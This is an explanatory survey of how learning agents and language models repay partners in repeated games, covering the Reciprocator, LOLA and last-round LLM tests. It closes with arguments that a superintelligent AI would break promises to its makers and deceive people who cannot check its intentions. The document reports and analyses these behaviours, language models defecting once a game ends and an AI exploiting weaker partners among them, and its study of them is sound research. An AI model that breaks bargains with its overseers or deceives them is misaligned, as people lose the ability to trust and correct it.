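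Selfish learners tend to defect in social dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more in the current round, so the algorithm soon learns to do it more often. Cooperating might teach the partner to cooperate, but that reward arrives only after the partner's policy has changed, perhaps many updates later. The basic algorithm treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, so it doesn't credit cooperation for that change. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) trained two such learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −2, and both learners ended at −1.98.

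### Frozen policies and learning ones

After training, a researcher can freeze a policy or let it keep learning, and this choice can strongly affect how the agent treats a benefactor that has nothing left to give. A frozen policy no longer adapts to reward. If it helps a partner unconditionally, it will keep doing so even when helping lowers its reward, like the simulated populations whose inherited generosity could not change within a lifetime. If it plays something like tit-for-tat, it will stop helping a disabled partner almost at once, because the partner no longer helps it. The policy itself has not changed, so it would start helping again if the partner recovered.

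An agent that keeps learning after its partner can no longer give anything back can lose the habit of repaying. Each repayment that lowers the agent's reward and brings nothing in return makes the next one slightly less likely, until the agent might not repay even a partner that could give again.

### Matching a partner's niceness

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agent together. Innovators learn only from the environment's reward. Imitators also receive a reward for being as nice as the innovator, where N is a score of how nice an agent has recently been:

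added reward = −(N of imitator − N of innovator)²

If the innovator's score is −3 and the imitator's is −1, the imitator receives a penalty of 4, which it can reduce by behaving worse. There is no penalty if the scores match. The algorithm scales the penalty to a set share of the agent's total reward.

The researchers calculated N in two ways, one of which was a hand-written rule for each game. In Coins, two players move around a small grid where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The rule for Coins subtracts 1 each time this happens and gives older instances less weight.

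In the other version, a network learns how the innovator's actions affect the imitator:

niceness of an action = the imitator's expected reward given the situation and the action − its expected reward given the situation alone

The same network then scores the imitator's own actions. Over 100 test episodes of Coins, it gave an average score of −0.35 for taking the other player's coin and almost exactly zero for anything else, so it had learned which action harms the other player in this game.

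Both versions earned more in Coins than pairs of selfish learners, but did worse than an older method that learns a fully cooperative policy and a fully selfish one and switches between them. Eccles and colleagues think the older method's sharper responses were easier for a partner to learn from.

They also tested groups of five, with one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, players eat apples that grow only if someone clears waste from a river. The innovator learned to lead regular trips to the river, the imitators joined in, and the group earned far more than five selfish players did. In Harvest, apples regrow more slowly when few are left nearby. Selfish players stripped the trees so fast that their average picking time was a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway for an even harvest. Groups with imitators spread their harvest more evenly.

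The imitators seem to have been responding to the innovator, not just behaving well in general. The researchers trained a separate model to predict moves in Cleanup and used it to measure how strongly each player influenced the others. The innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97 with the hand-written score but much weaker, at 0.35, with the learned one. Influence between selfish players was 0.27.

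If the innovator loses all power over the imitator's reward, knowing the innovator's action no longer changes the imitator's expected reward. The learned score for every action, including the imitator's own, therefore eventually becomes zero. The imitator then loses nothing by failing to reciprocate, so it no longer has a motive to do so.

The hand-written score counts actions, not their effects, so it would still apply to a disabled innovator, but the imitator's response would depend on the game. In Coins, an innovator that cannot move steals nothing, so the imitator minimises its penalty by stealing nothing from it. In Cleanup, the score counts pieces of waste removed, so an innovator that cannot clean scores zero, and the imitator minimises its penalty by cleaning nothing either.

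No one has tested either prediction. The learned version might also fail before it had time to fade, because it works only if both players have the same possible actions, observations and payoffs, which is no longer true once one partner is disabled.

Eccles and colleagues ran one experiment in which good behaviour stopped being rewarded. They took an innovator that had learned to clean the river alongside four imitators, put several copies of it together without any imitators, and let them keep learning. The copies soon cleaned less, and the group's earnings fell. The innovator had apparently cleaned because others copied it, and it unlearned this when they no longer did. However, every copy could still clean, so the experiment removed the partners' tendency to respond but not their ability to help. The innovator had also been setting an example rather than repaying anyone. The experiment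 is good evidence that kindness learned for its returns disappears with further learning once the returns stop, but it doesn't show what the imitators would have done for an innovator with nothing to give.

### Keeping a balance

Zhou and colleagues designed an agent, the Reciprocator, that keeps an account with its partner. The account is in units of value influence, which is the difference an agent's action makes to the other's expected reward, compared with what the agent usually does in that situation. At each step t the Reciprocator updates its balance B and receives an added reward:

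B(t) = B(t − 1) + partner's influence on Reciprocator − Reciprocator's influence on partner

added reward(t) = B(t − 1) × Reciprocator's influence on partner

A positive balance means that the partner has done more for the Reciprocator than the Reciprocator has done in return. The Reciprocator then earns extra reward for helping the partner and loses some for harming it. When the balance is negative, the Reciprocator earns extra reward for harming the partner. Suppose the partner does something worth 2 to the Reciprocator, which then helps the partner three times, each time by 1.

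| Step | Partner's influence | Reciprocator's influence | Added reward | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | −1 |

If the partner lost all its power after step 1, and the Reciprocator's estimates correctly reflected this, the rest of the table would stay the same. The Reciprocator would have a reason to help until it had repaid what it had received, and none after that. This is close to the strict debt theory of what children owe their parents.

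Zhou and colleagues subtract the Reciprocator's own influence because it could otherwise keep rewarding or punishing a partner without ever clearing the balance. Without the subtraction, the agent could never clear its debt. The balance in the example would stay at 2, and every later act of help worth 1 would earn 2, whether or not the partner could respond. Even so, the debt might not last long, since Zhou and colleagues treat the balance as a record of what happened within an episode.

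Because the Reciprocator measures influence against a partner's usual behaviour, a partner who helps every time has no measured influence. Zhou and colleagues think this explains the swings they saw when a Reciprocator played a selfish learner over many sampled rounds. The Reciprocator first learned to cooperate in a tit-for-tat fashion, and the learner cooperated in return. The learner could still help after that, but as its behaviour became predictable, its measured influence fell to zero. The ordinary reward then dominated, and the Reciprocator went back to exploiting the learner. The harm it did and the learner's renewed defection restored the motive to reciprocate, and the cycle began again.

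A sudden disability could be worse. If a partner has regularly provided help worth 2 and can no longer act, each missing act of help initially counts as an influence of −2. The balance turns negative, and the Reciprocator earns extra reward for harming a partner that simply can't help. If the partner still takes the same actions but they no longer have any effect, the Reciprocator uses its old estimates and credits the partner with help that never arrives. Both errors last until the estimates are corrected, and the Reciprocator updates them only every few episodes, using a store of past experience.

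### Cooperating to shape what a partner learns

Learning-aware methods credit cooperation for its effect on the partner's future behavior, an effect that basic algorithms miss. The best known is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to earn more against the partner's current policy, while a LOLA agent predicts the partner's next policy update and adjusts its own policy to earn more against the updated one. This requires access to the partner's policy and learning process, or a model of them.

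Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS) needs no such access. It treats a series of the partner's learning episodes as one long game and learns by trial and error how to steer the partner. This requires partners that it can repeatedly reset to their untrained state.

If the partner has no effect on the agent's reward, the agent gains nothing by changing the partner's policy. LOLA's extra term is then zero, and it updates just as a selfish learner would. The term is also zero if the partner can still affect the agent's reward but has stopped learning, although a selfish learner may still benefit from cooperating with a partner that plays tit-for-tat. These methods are the clearest artificial example of instrumental reciprocity, because their reward includes no term for what the partner has done in the past.

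Zhou and colleagues compared them with the Reciprocator in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, calculating the expected scores exactly instead of sampling rounds.

| Pair | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two Reciprocators | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Two MFOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| Reciprocator and selfish learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| LOLA and selfish learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
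| MFOS and selfish learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| MFOS and Reciprocator | −0.98 | −1.06 |

MFOS agents cooperate almost perfectly with each other. Against a selfish learner, though, MFOS does better than it would under mutual cooperation, while its partner does almost as badly as under mutual defection. The selfish learner can still help or harm MFOS, but it is easier to manipulate. If a recipient like MFOS outgrew its benefactor, it would probably cooperate only as long as the benefactor could resist exploitation. The Reciprocator, by contrast, took almost no advantage of the selfish learner in this version of the game.

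### Help that the recipient cannot see

An agent can respond to a benefactor's help, or to the lack of it, only if it can detect that help. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) studied help that the recipient doesn't see. They named their task after Manitokan, a practice in which Indigenous peoples of the North American plains left goods at effigies for others to use.

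Two agents share a grid with one key and a door each. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both receive a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there.

Malenfant and Richards tested a range of standard algorithms, with ten training runs of each. All of them opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Many had almost entirely stopped dropping the key, and telling the agents whether they held the key or had opened their door did not solve the problem. When the agents also received a record of their own last action, those using a plain policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly towards actions that earned more, succeeded much more often than random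 agents. The more elaborate algorithms still failed.

Even the successful agents varied a lot. The shared reward depends on the partner's policy, which changes between updates, so the value of dropping the key keeps shifting. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the update:

correction = gradient of J × 1/E[log π]

Here J is the expected shared reward, the gradient is the direction of policy change that would raise J, and E[log π] is the average logarithm of the probability that the partner's policy gives to its final action. A simpler version, self-correction, uses the agent's own policy instead. In runs of 26,000 episodes, both corrected and uncorrected agents reached fairly high success rates, but those with self-correction were the most consistent. Two variants of LOLA had similar median success but varied more.

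This task tests whether agents can learn which actions lead to a shared reward, not whether they repay favours. The agent that drops the key does so because it gains when its partner's door opens. If the partner could no longer open its door, dropping the key would bring no reward, and the correction would have no successful episodes to learn from. But the agent would also lose almost nothing by dropping the key, because it has already used it, so further learning would do little to weaken the habit. In Cleanup, by contrast, every moment at the river is time away from the apples. Other things equal, agents should therefore continue favours that sacrifice little reward for longer after a benefactor's decline than favours that sacrifice more.

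### When reciprocity depends on needing the partner

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, put the partner's importance directly into the formula for reciprocity. "Coopetition" is a term from management research for relationships that mix cooperation and competition, such as the one between Apple and the developers who sell through its App Store. They define reciprocity sensitivity, or how strongly agent i responds to a change in agent j's behaviour, as

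ρ = ρ₀ × D^η

D is i's dependence on j, from 0 to 1. ρ₀ is a basic tendency to reciprocate, and η, which is at least 1, controls how quickly sensitivity falls as dependence falls. The full reciprocity term multiplies ρ by trust and by 1 + ωD. The table sets ρ₀ and trust at 1 and ω at 0.6.

| Dependence D | Sensitivity if η = 1 | Sensitivity if η = 1.5 | Full weight if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 |
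| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At zero dependence, the agent doesn't respond to the partner at all, whatever the partner did before. Two other terms in the model, which give the agent a stake in the partner's payoff, also fall to zero, leaving only the agent's own payoff. Pant and Yu reason that people respond weakly to those whose behaviour has little effect on them. That is plausible for a new kindness or slight, but it takes for granted that people stop repaying a past kindness once they no longer need the benefactor. In every configuration tested, the simulated agents responded more strongly to partners they depended on more. That follows from the formula, so it isn't independent evidence that reciprocity works this way.

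The model also treats disability as misconduct while dependence lasts. It compares a partner's current contribution with the partner's average over the last few periods. Suppose the average covers five periods, and a partner that has always contributed 1 becomes unable to contribute. Over the next five periods, the partner falls short of its average by 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Each shortfall counts as a defection and reduces trust. From the sixth period on, a contribution of zero is normal and produces no response. The partner's earlier steady help produced no response either, because it was also normal.

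Calling this term reciprocity is also questionable because, as Pant and Yu define it, its value depends on what the partner does and not on what the agent does in return. An agent that maximises the term gains by getting its partner to be kinder than usual, which is an instrumental aim.

In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) turned this model and three related ones into twenty test environments. One is a gift exchange between unequal partners, based on laboratory labour markets in which workers often respond to a high wage with high effort, even though no contract requires it. In each of 100 steps, an employer sets a wage and a worker then chooses how hard to work.

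Pant and Yu rank algorithms by their average return over this task and four others about reciprocity. COMA, which uses information about all the agents during training, averaged about 126,000, and ISAC, whose agents learn separately, averaged about 122,000. The difference between these two approaches was not statistically reliable. A fixed tit-for-tat rule scored about 110,000, more than 12 of the 16 learning algorithms, including LOLA at about 78,000. Random play scored about 43,000, and two of the learning algorithms scored lower. These averages don't show whether workers responded to high wages with effort. The returns also include a share of the partner's payoff, so an agent can score well simply because its partner does.

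The software lets researchers set D to zero in the reward, so that each agent is rewarded only for its own payoff. In the reciprocity tasks, this typically reduced returns by about 29%. Some of that drop occurs simply because the partner's payoff is no longer counted. The agents also trained with zero dependence from the start, so they had no earlier habit of repayment to lose. Pant and Yu plan to vary when they remove dependence to find out why training breaks down for some algorithms. If they also recorded how each agent treated its partner before and after the change, they would learn something about whether reciprocity lasts.

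### An experiment that weakens the benefactor

None of the experiments above disables a partner after an agent has learned to repay it. A suitable game would give each of two players an orchard that grows slowly by itself and faster when the other player clears its water channel. Clearing the other player's channel takes time away from picking apples. Each player needs a visible tool to clear a channel, and neither can harm the other.

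During training, the recipient plays with many partners. Some help first and then match the recipient's recent help, some have the tool but never use it, and some have no tool. The recipient can therefore learn to repay help, and also learn that a partner without the tool can't help. It never meets a partner who helps and then loses the tool. Training continues until the recipient's behaviour settles. The researchers repeat the training about 20 times for each kind of agent: selfish learners, imitators, Reciprocators and LOLA agents. The LOLA agents need partners that also learn.

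Halfway through each test episode, the benefactor permanently loses its tool. It can still pick apples, so it still gains from the recipient's help. The researchers compare this with three control conditions.

| Partner in the first half | Partner in the second half | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Loses the tool | Repayment after a loss of capacity |
| Helps | Keeps the tool and goes on helping | Ordinary repayment |
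| Helps | Keeps the tool but stops helping | Response to a refusal that costs the recipient just as much |
| Has no tool | Has no tool | Help for a partner who never gave any |

The last condition is the equivalent of the second old carpenter, who had never helped the apprentice.

The researchers record what share of the second half the recipient spends clearing its partner's channel. Suppose this is 30% for a benefactor who keeps helping, 12% for one who has lost the tool, and 5% for a partner who never had one. Subtracting the 5% baseline leaves 25 points of repayment for the benefactor who keeps helping and 7 for the one who lost the tool, so 28% of the repayment survives the loss.

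They should first take this measure with the policy frozen, over perhaps 1,000 episodes. They should then let a copy of the agent keep learning for as long as the original training took, with every benefactor losing its tool halfway through each episode, and record how quickly the extra help declines. Another copy should keep learning with benefactors that keep their tools, to check whether its behaviour drifts even without the loss. For imitators and Reciprocators, they should run the learning phase twice, once with the estimates of niceness or influence fixed and once with them updating. If repayment lasts only while the estimates are fixed, it depended on outdated beliefs about what the partner could do.

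Finally, the researchers give the benefactor its tool back. An agent that had merely reacted to the missing help should resume repaying within an episode or so, but one that had unlearned repayment would need retraining.

A selfish agent whose learning has been frozen might do well on this test, because its network may have learned to help partners who helped it and never had a reason to make an exception for one who lost the tool. If it keeps learning, its costly help for benefactors who can no longer help should fall towards the level it gives to partners who never helped. The extra help would last indefinitely only if the reward itself favoured it. A Reciprocator's reward would do so if its balance lasted and it never subtracted what it had already repaid.

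## Language models in repeated games that end

Imitators and Reciprocators repay because their designers wrote repayment into the reward. A language model may repay without ever having been rewarded for it in a game. It first learns to predict the next word in a large body of human writing, which includes thank-you letters, novels about ungrateful children and textbooks on game theory. Its developer then trains it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to make it a useful assistant. Either stage could leave it with a tendency to return favours.

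To play a game, a language model takes the rules and the history of earlier rounds as text and outputs a move. Its weights stay fixed during play, like a frozen policy's. All its information about its partner is in that text, so a researcher can end the relationship or disable the partner by adding a sentence.

*Social Priors* (2026) provides some evidence that a model's training text affects how it treats a partner with a good record. The researchers trained some versions of a model on prosocial descriptions of people who use AI and others on antisocial ones, then had them play the sender in trust games. After ten exchanges in which the partner had returned plenty, the prosocial versions sent about $8.60 to an AI user, while the antisocial versions sent $3.70. The antisocial versions sent $7.30 to a partner with the same record who was described only as a person. These sums measure trust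 more than gratitude, because the sender could still receive another good return.

### Changing the odds of another round

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 games of ten rounds each, 63 of them from the prisoner's dilemma family. They also paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated after the first round. Even when the prompt explained the partner's pattern in advance, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earned it the most points. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round 3.

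GPT-4 could therefore respond differently to the same lapse depending on what might have caused it. This matters when a benefactor has become too weak to help, because the failure can look like a refusal. But every game had ten rounds, so the experiment didn't test how the prospect of future rounds affected GPT-4's responses.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat. Each tournament had five phases of 276 matches, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round and stated that chance in the prompt.

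Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player earned nothing. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round. A selfish player should therefore keep cooperating with tit-for-tat only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds.

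| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini did roughly what the calculation recommends. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had least to gain, and selection eliminated it by the third phase of that tournament. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. Three-quarters of the matches in the last row also ended after a single round, so most of the choices there were opening moves, made before the partner had done anything to repay.

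The models also wrote a short explanation of every move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of them. In the tournament with the shortest matches, 146 of Gemini's 148 sampled explanations mentioned how long the game might last, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the match would end and then decided to cooperate because this "could foster trust" if the match continued.

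When the chance of another round was 75%, Gemini cooperated in 63% of the sampled moves where it mentioned the horizon and 82% of those where it didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini's reasoning helps determine its moves. That is plausible, but a hostile partner could also lead Gemini both to mention the horizon and to defect.

### An announced last round

A known last round is a clearer test of whether reciprocity persists than a high chance that the game will end. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, telling them in the prompt that the game would last ten rounds with the same player. The table gives cooperation rates for eight of the models, averaged over ten games, four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The last column covers all rounds.

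| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Cooperated after the partner had cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% | 63% |
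| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | Under 1% | 2% |

The change from round 9 to round 10 is more informative than the level of cooperation, because the partners included programs that always defect. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about equally often in round 9. In round 10, Gemini stopped cooperating completely, while Claude cooperated as often as before. In laboratory games, people typically kept up about half of their repayment when they knew the game was ending. The share of cooperation these models kept up ranges from none to all, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is close to the human figure.

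Claude Opus 4.6 may have kept cooperating in the last round with nearly every partner that had just cooperated. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in 57% of last-round games if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in the round before. Affonso reports last-round rates only for all partners together, so we can't check whether this happened. The sample is also small, since Claude Opus 4.6 played each partner once in each game. Its rates correspond to cooperation in 40 of 72 games in round 9 and 41 in round 10.

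Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, since its explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, but allows that it may not have applied the argument for defecting. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. An instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game was open-ended than when it had a fixed length, but it seemed to associate open-ended games with cooperation without working back from the last round. Whether the game had a fixed length did not affect smaller models, or models of any size that had learned only from text, so a model can cooperate in the last round because it does not take the game's ending into account.

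The models that stop cooperating often explain their choice by referring to future rounds. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), Mixtral played a three-round prisoner's dilemma with a partner that cooperated in the first two rounds. It inferred that the partner was cooperative, but defected in the third because "there are no future rounds to consider for reciprocity." This reasoning is a clear example of instrumental reciprocity. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes an agent that stopped cooperating more gradually. Each player chose a quantity, and a larger choice reduced the other's profit. The agent raised its quantity a little in the second-to-last round and chose the purely selfish amount in the last.

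These tests work only if the prompt says when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which had compared models' steady cooperation with what theory predicts for players who know which round is last. The prompts had never stated the game's length, so the models' cooperation in round 15 was not evidence that a motive persists when players know the game is ending.

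### When the model has the upper hand

A recipient who outgrows her benefactor may also gain power over him. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one of four agents power over the other three, though they had done it no particular favours. The four draw on a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120, and the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. In one version, three "peasants" can each take up to $30, and then a "king" can take any amount of what remains. The same language model plays all four roles.

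GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B kept the pool going in all five runs when all four players had equal power, but never when one was king. GPT-4o succeeded in all five runs either way, though its king went from taking about $15 in round 11 to about $75 in round 12. The stated reason was that in the final month there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration."

Taking $60 more earned the king only $5 and cost the three peasants $45 between them. A player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves, so each extra dollar brings the king 1/3 − 1/4, or about 8 cents, and costs each peasant 25 cents. The peasants had held back for eleven rounds, but any concern the king had for them was too weak to make it give up $5. However, the peasants had their own reasons for holding back, and in the last round they also switched to maximising their own payoffs.

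Borah also replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names such as "Agent D" in games with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Neither model's behaviour changed noticeably, so the power mattered rather than the title. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), by contrast, tested price negotiations in which the prompt described one side as having a better alternative to a deal and less time pressure. Models conceded more when they were strong and less when they were weak. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, made its largest concessions as a buyer with the advantage. The two results may differ because the king's power changed which moves it could make, whereas a negotiator had to work out what its advantage was worth. So telling a model that it has overtaken its benefactor might have little effect until the game gives it something to take.

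### A helper with nothing left to give

No published experiment seems to have tested how a language model treats a partner that helped it earlier but can no longer reward or punish it. One-shot trust games come fairly close, because the recipient has just received something and can expect nothing more. According to *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard exchanged far more than zero in such games. ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more in repeated games, but Bard did not.

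How much a model returns in a one-shot game may depend on its prior assumptions about how people behave. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimated GPT-4.1's prior assumptions about how trustworthy people are, and this estimate helped predict how much GPT-4.1 itself returned. GPT-4.1 may have been imitating a typical recipient. If so, its treatment of a powerless benefactor would depend on how people in its training text usually treat one, and that text includes examples of both loyalty and neglect.

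*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) used a longer history, in which fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models played ten rounds of a points-sharing game in small groups before making one-shot decisions. When someone's own record conflicted with their group's, the stronger models went by the person's record. Past conduct can therefore influence a choice that brings no later return, though having a good record isn't the same as having done the chooser a favour. Belonging to the same group had a large effect when agents gave up nothing by giving points away, but this effect collapsed in every model that showed it once agents could keep the points for themselves.

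A direct test should therefore require the model to give up points to repay its partner. The rest of the test could follow the orchard experiment proposed for reinforcement-learning agents, except that the researchers would add a sentence to the prompt instead of removing a tool. The sentence would state that the partner can still receive points but can no longer send any or affect the model's score.

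### Why the answers are hard to interpret

A model trained on texts about the prisoner's dilemma has been exposed to both the case for tit-for-tat and the argument for defecting at the end. Researchers usually replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, but the payoffs still identify the game. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers much less useful. The models were therefore probably not copying a known match, but they could still have been applying the textbook rule of defecting when the game is likely to end soon. Gemini 3 Pro may defect in round 10 because that is the expected answer to an exercise, and it might treat a former helper quite differently in an office task. Claude's cooperation could likewise reflect a learned idea of how a nice player behaves.

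A model's choices can also depend on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues changed the order of the options, their labels and the currency, but adding one sentence about mistakes changed its behaviour. The tournament prompts included an instruction to maximise total score, so a model that defected was partly following instructions. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the stated goal but did not do so on a large scale.

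A model's written reasons sometimes match its actions, as they did for GPT-4o's king, but often they don't. Llama 3.3 70B's king wrote of "balancing extraction with conservation" but still took $60 in some cases. The antisocial versions in *Social Priors* scored lower than the original model on a trust questionnaire, yet sent more money than it did to partners with no record. If a model writes that it will always be grateful to someone, it may only be producing the polite sentence that usually follows a favour. It would be better evidence if the model gave up points for that partner under many different wordings, including some that don't resemble a game.

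Even a stable tendency in one model may not carry over to its successor. Across Affonso's cooperation games, the cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for the later GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. All these figures are for models from early 2026 or before and may be a poor guide to the stronger models released since.

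## Arguments over whether a more capable AI would repay its makers

Language models still depend on people for electricity, hardware and further training. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, might not need them. Its makers would then be in the old carpenter's position, with nothing left to give in return. No experiment can yet show how it would treat them, so the dispute rests on arguments from evolution, history and game theory.

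People who expect a more capable AI to treat its makers well may have different motives in mind. The AI might be grateful to its makers, regard them as parents, keep a bargain it made while it was weak, or go on trading with them because trade still benefited it. Trade requires only instrumental reciprocity, and it would stop when people had nothing left that the AI wanted. Gratitude, filial feeling and promise-keeping would have to persist after people stopped being useful to it.

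### A promise made while weak

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI that cares nothing for people would break a bargain with them once it became a superintelligence. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a young AI of this kind that people could still shut down. People agree to let it grow into a superintelligence in exchange for its promise to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future that humans would consider wonderful.

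Yudkowsky and Soares begin by asking why people keep promises to someone who has already done his part. A reputation for reliability is valuable, but its rewards come late, and natural selection has difficulty finding genes that make people honest only when their reputation is at stake. A general distaste for cheating was easier to produce, so honour is a shortcut that evolution happened upon. Delton and colleagues similarly explain generosity towards strangers as a by-product of ordinary reciprocity. An AI gets its dispositions from gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights during training, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that gradient descent would find the same shortcut.

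An AI without honour would need a practical reason to repay its makers. But a superintelligence would need nothing from people, and they couldn't punish it. In the earlier condition for repaying, w ≥ c/(b + p), both b and p would be zero, so no chance of meeting again would be high enough to justify repaying.

People might still make safe bargains with an AI if they could tell which promises would hold. If a laboratory and its AI both knew that a reckless rival was two months from building a second AI that would destroy them all, both would gain from an honest deal. But even if the AI could bind itself to its promise, people would have no way of knowing that it had. It might be lying, or mistaken about what it would want once it was far more intelligent. The AI could offer people tools for inspecting it, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked.

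Yudkowsky and Soares compare trusting a more capable AI to repay its makers to buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so buying makes sense only if it has more than an 80% chance of working. Honest salesmen lose sales when buyers can't tell them from dishonest ones. Dishonest salesmen who can tell which buyers know about cars can sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everybody else. An AI might likewise keep its promises only to those who could check them.

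### A program that cooperates only on proof

Classical game theory predicts that even two superintelligences would betray each other in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. In 2014 their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published work on programs that can read each other's code before they play. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate.

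Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true," it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate." If it is provable, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. Each FairBot can establish this by reading the code, so by the theorem it can prove that both will cooperate, and it therefore cooperates. This works even if the two programs are in different programming languages.

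An agent of this kind could have a reason to repay a benefactor who had since lost all power, because the benefactor would never have helped if they had foreseen that the agent would not repay them. That reason depends on how well the benefactor could read the agent at the time of the deal, and people can't read a neural network well enough to predict what a far more capable version of it would do. PrudentBot, another of the institute's programs, illustrates the danger because it cooperates with programs like FairBot but exploits some that would cooperate regardless. Similarly, if people would have released the AI whatever it intended, it gains nothing by having been the kind that repays.

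### Whether a learned norm would last

The case against promises is weakest where it moves from evolution to training. A language model learns from an enormous number of examples of honour, while evolution had none to copy. The AI company Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have, that Claude may be "humanlike in many ways" because it emerged mainly from human experience. The company also expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default. As described earlier, some Claude models kept cooperating in an announced last round, though this may be because they failed to reason backwards from the end.

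Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They expect that a superintelligence would not keep those deals, and they would treat it as a different person from the weaker AI that made the promise. They point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

The disagreement is about whether a norm that a model has learned would survive a great increase in its abilities. Neither side has direct evidence. Reinforcement-learning agents that keep learning can lose habits that are no longer rewarded, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares if developers reward only results. Developers could also reward promise-keeping, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the model would learn some strange substitute instead.

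The comparison with a four-year-old is less convincing for gratitude than for promises, because a woman may ignore what she promised at four and still look after the parents who fed her then. The difficulty of checking promises is also mainly a reason for people not to rely on an AI, which may be loyal even if it can't prove it.

Even if people couldn't punish an AI for failing to reciprocate, other AIs might. If several powerful systems had to deal with one another, each might want a reputation for keeping its word. But the others might not care how it had treated people. European powers, for example, kept making treaties with each other while breaking the ones they had made with Native Americans.

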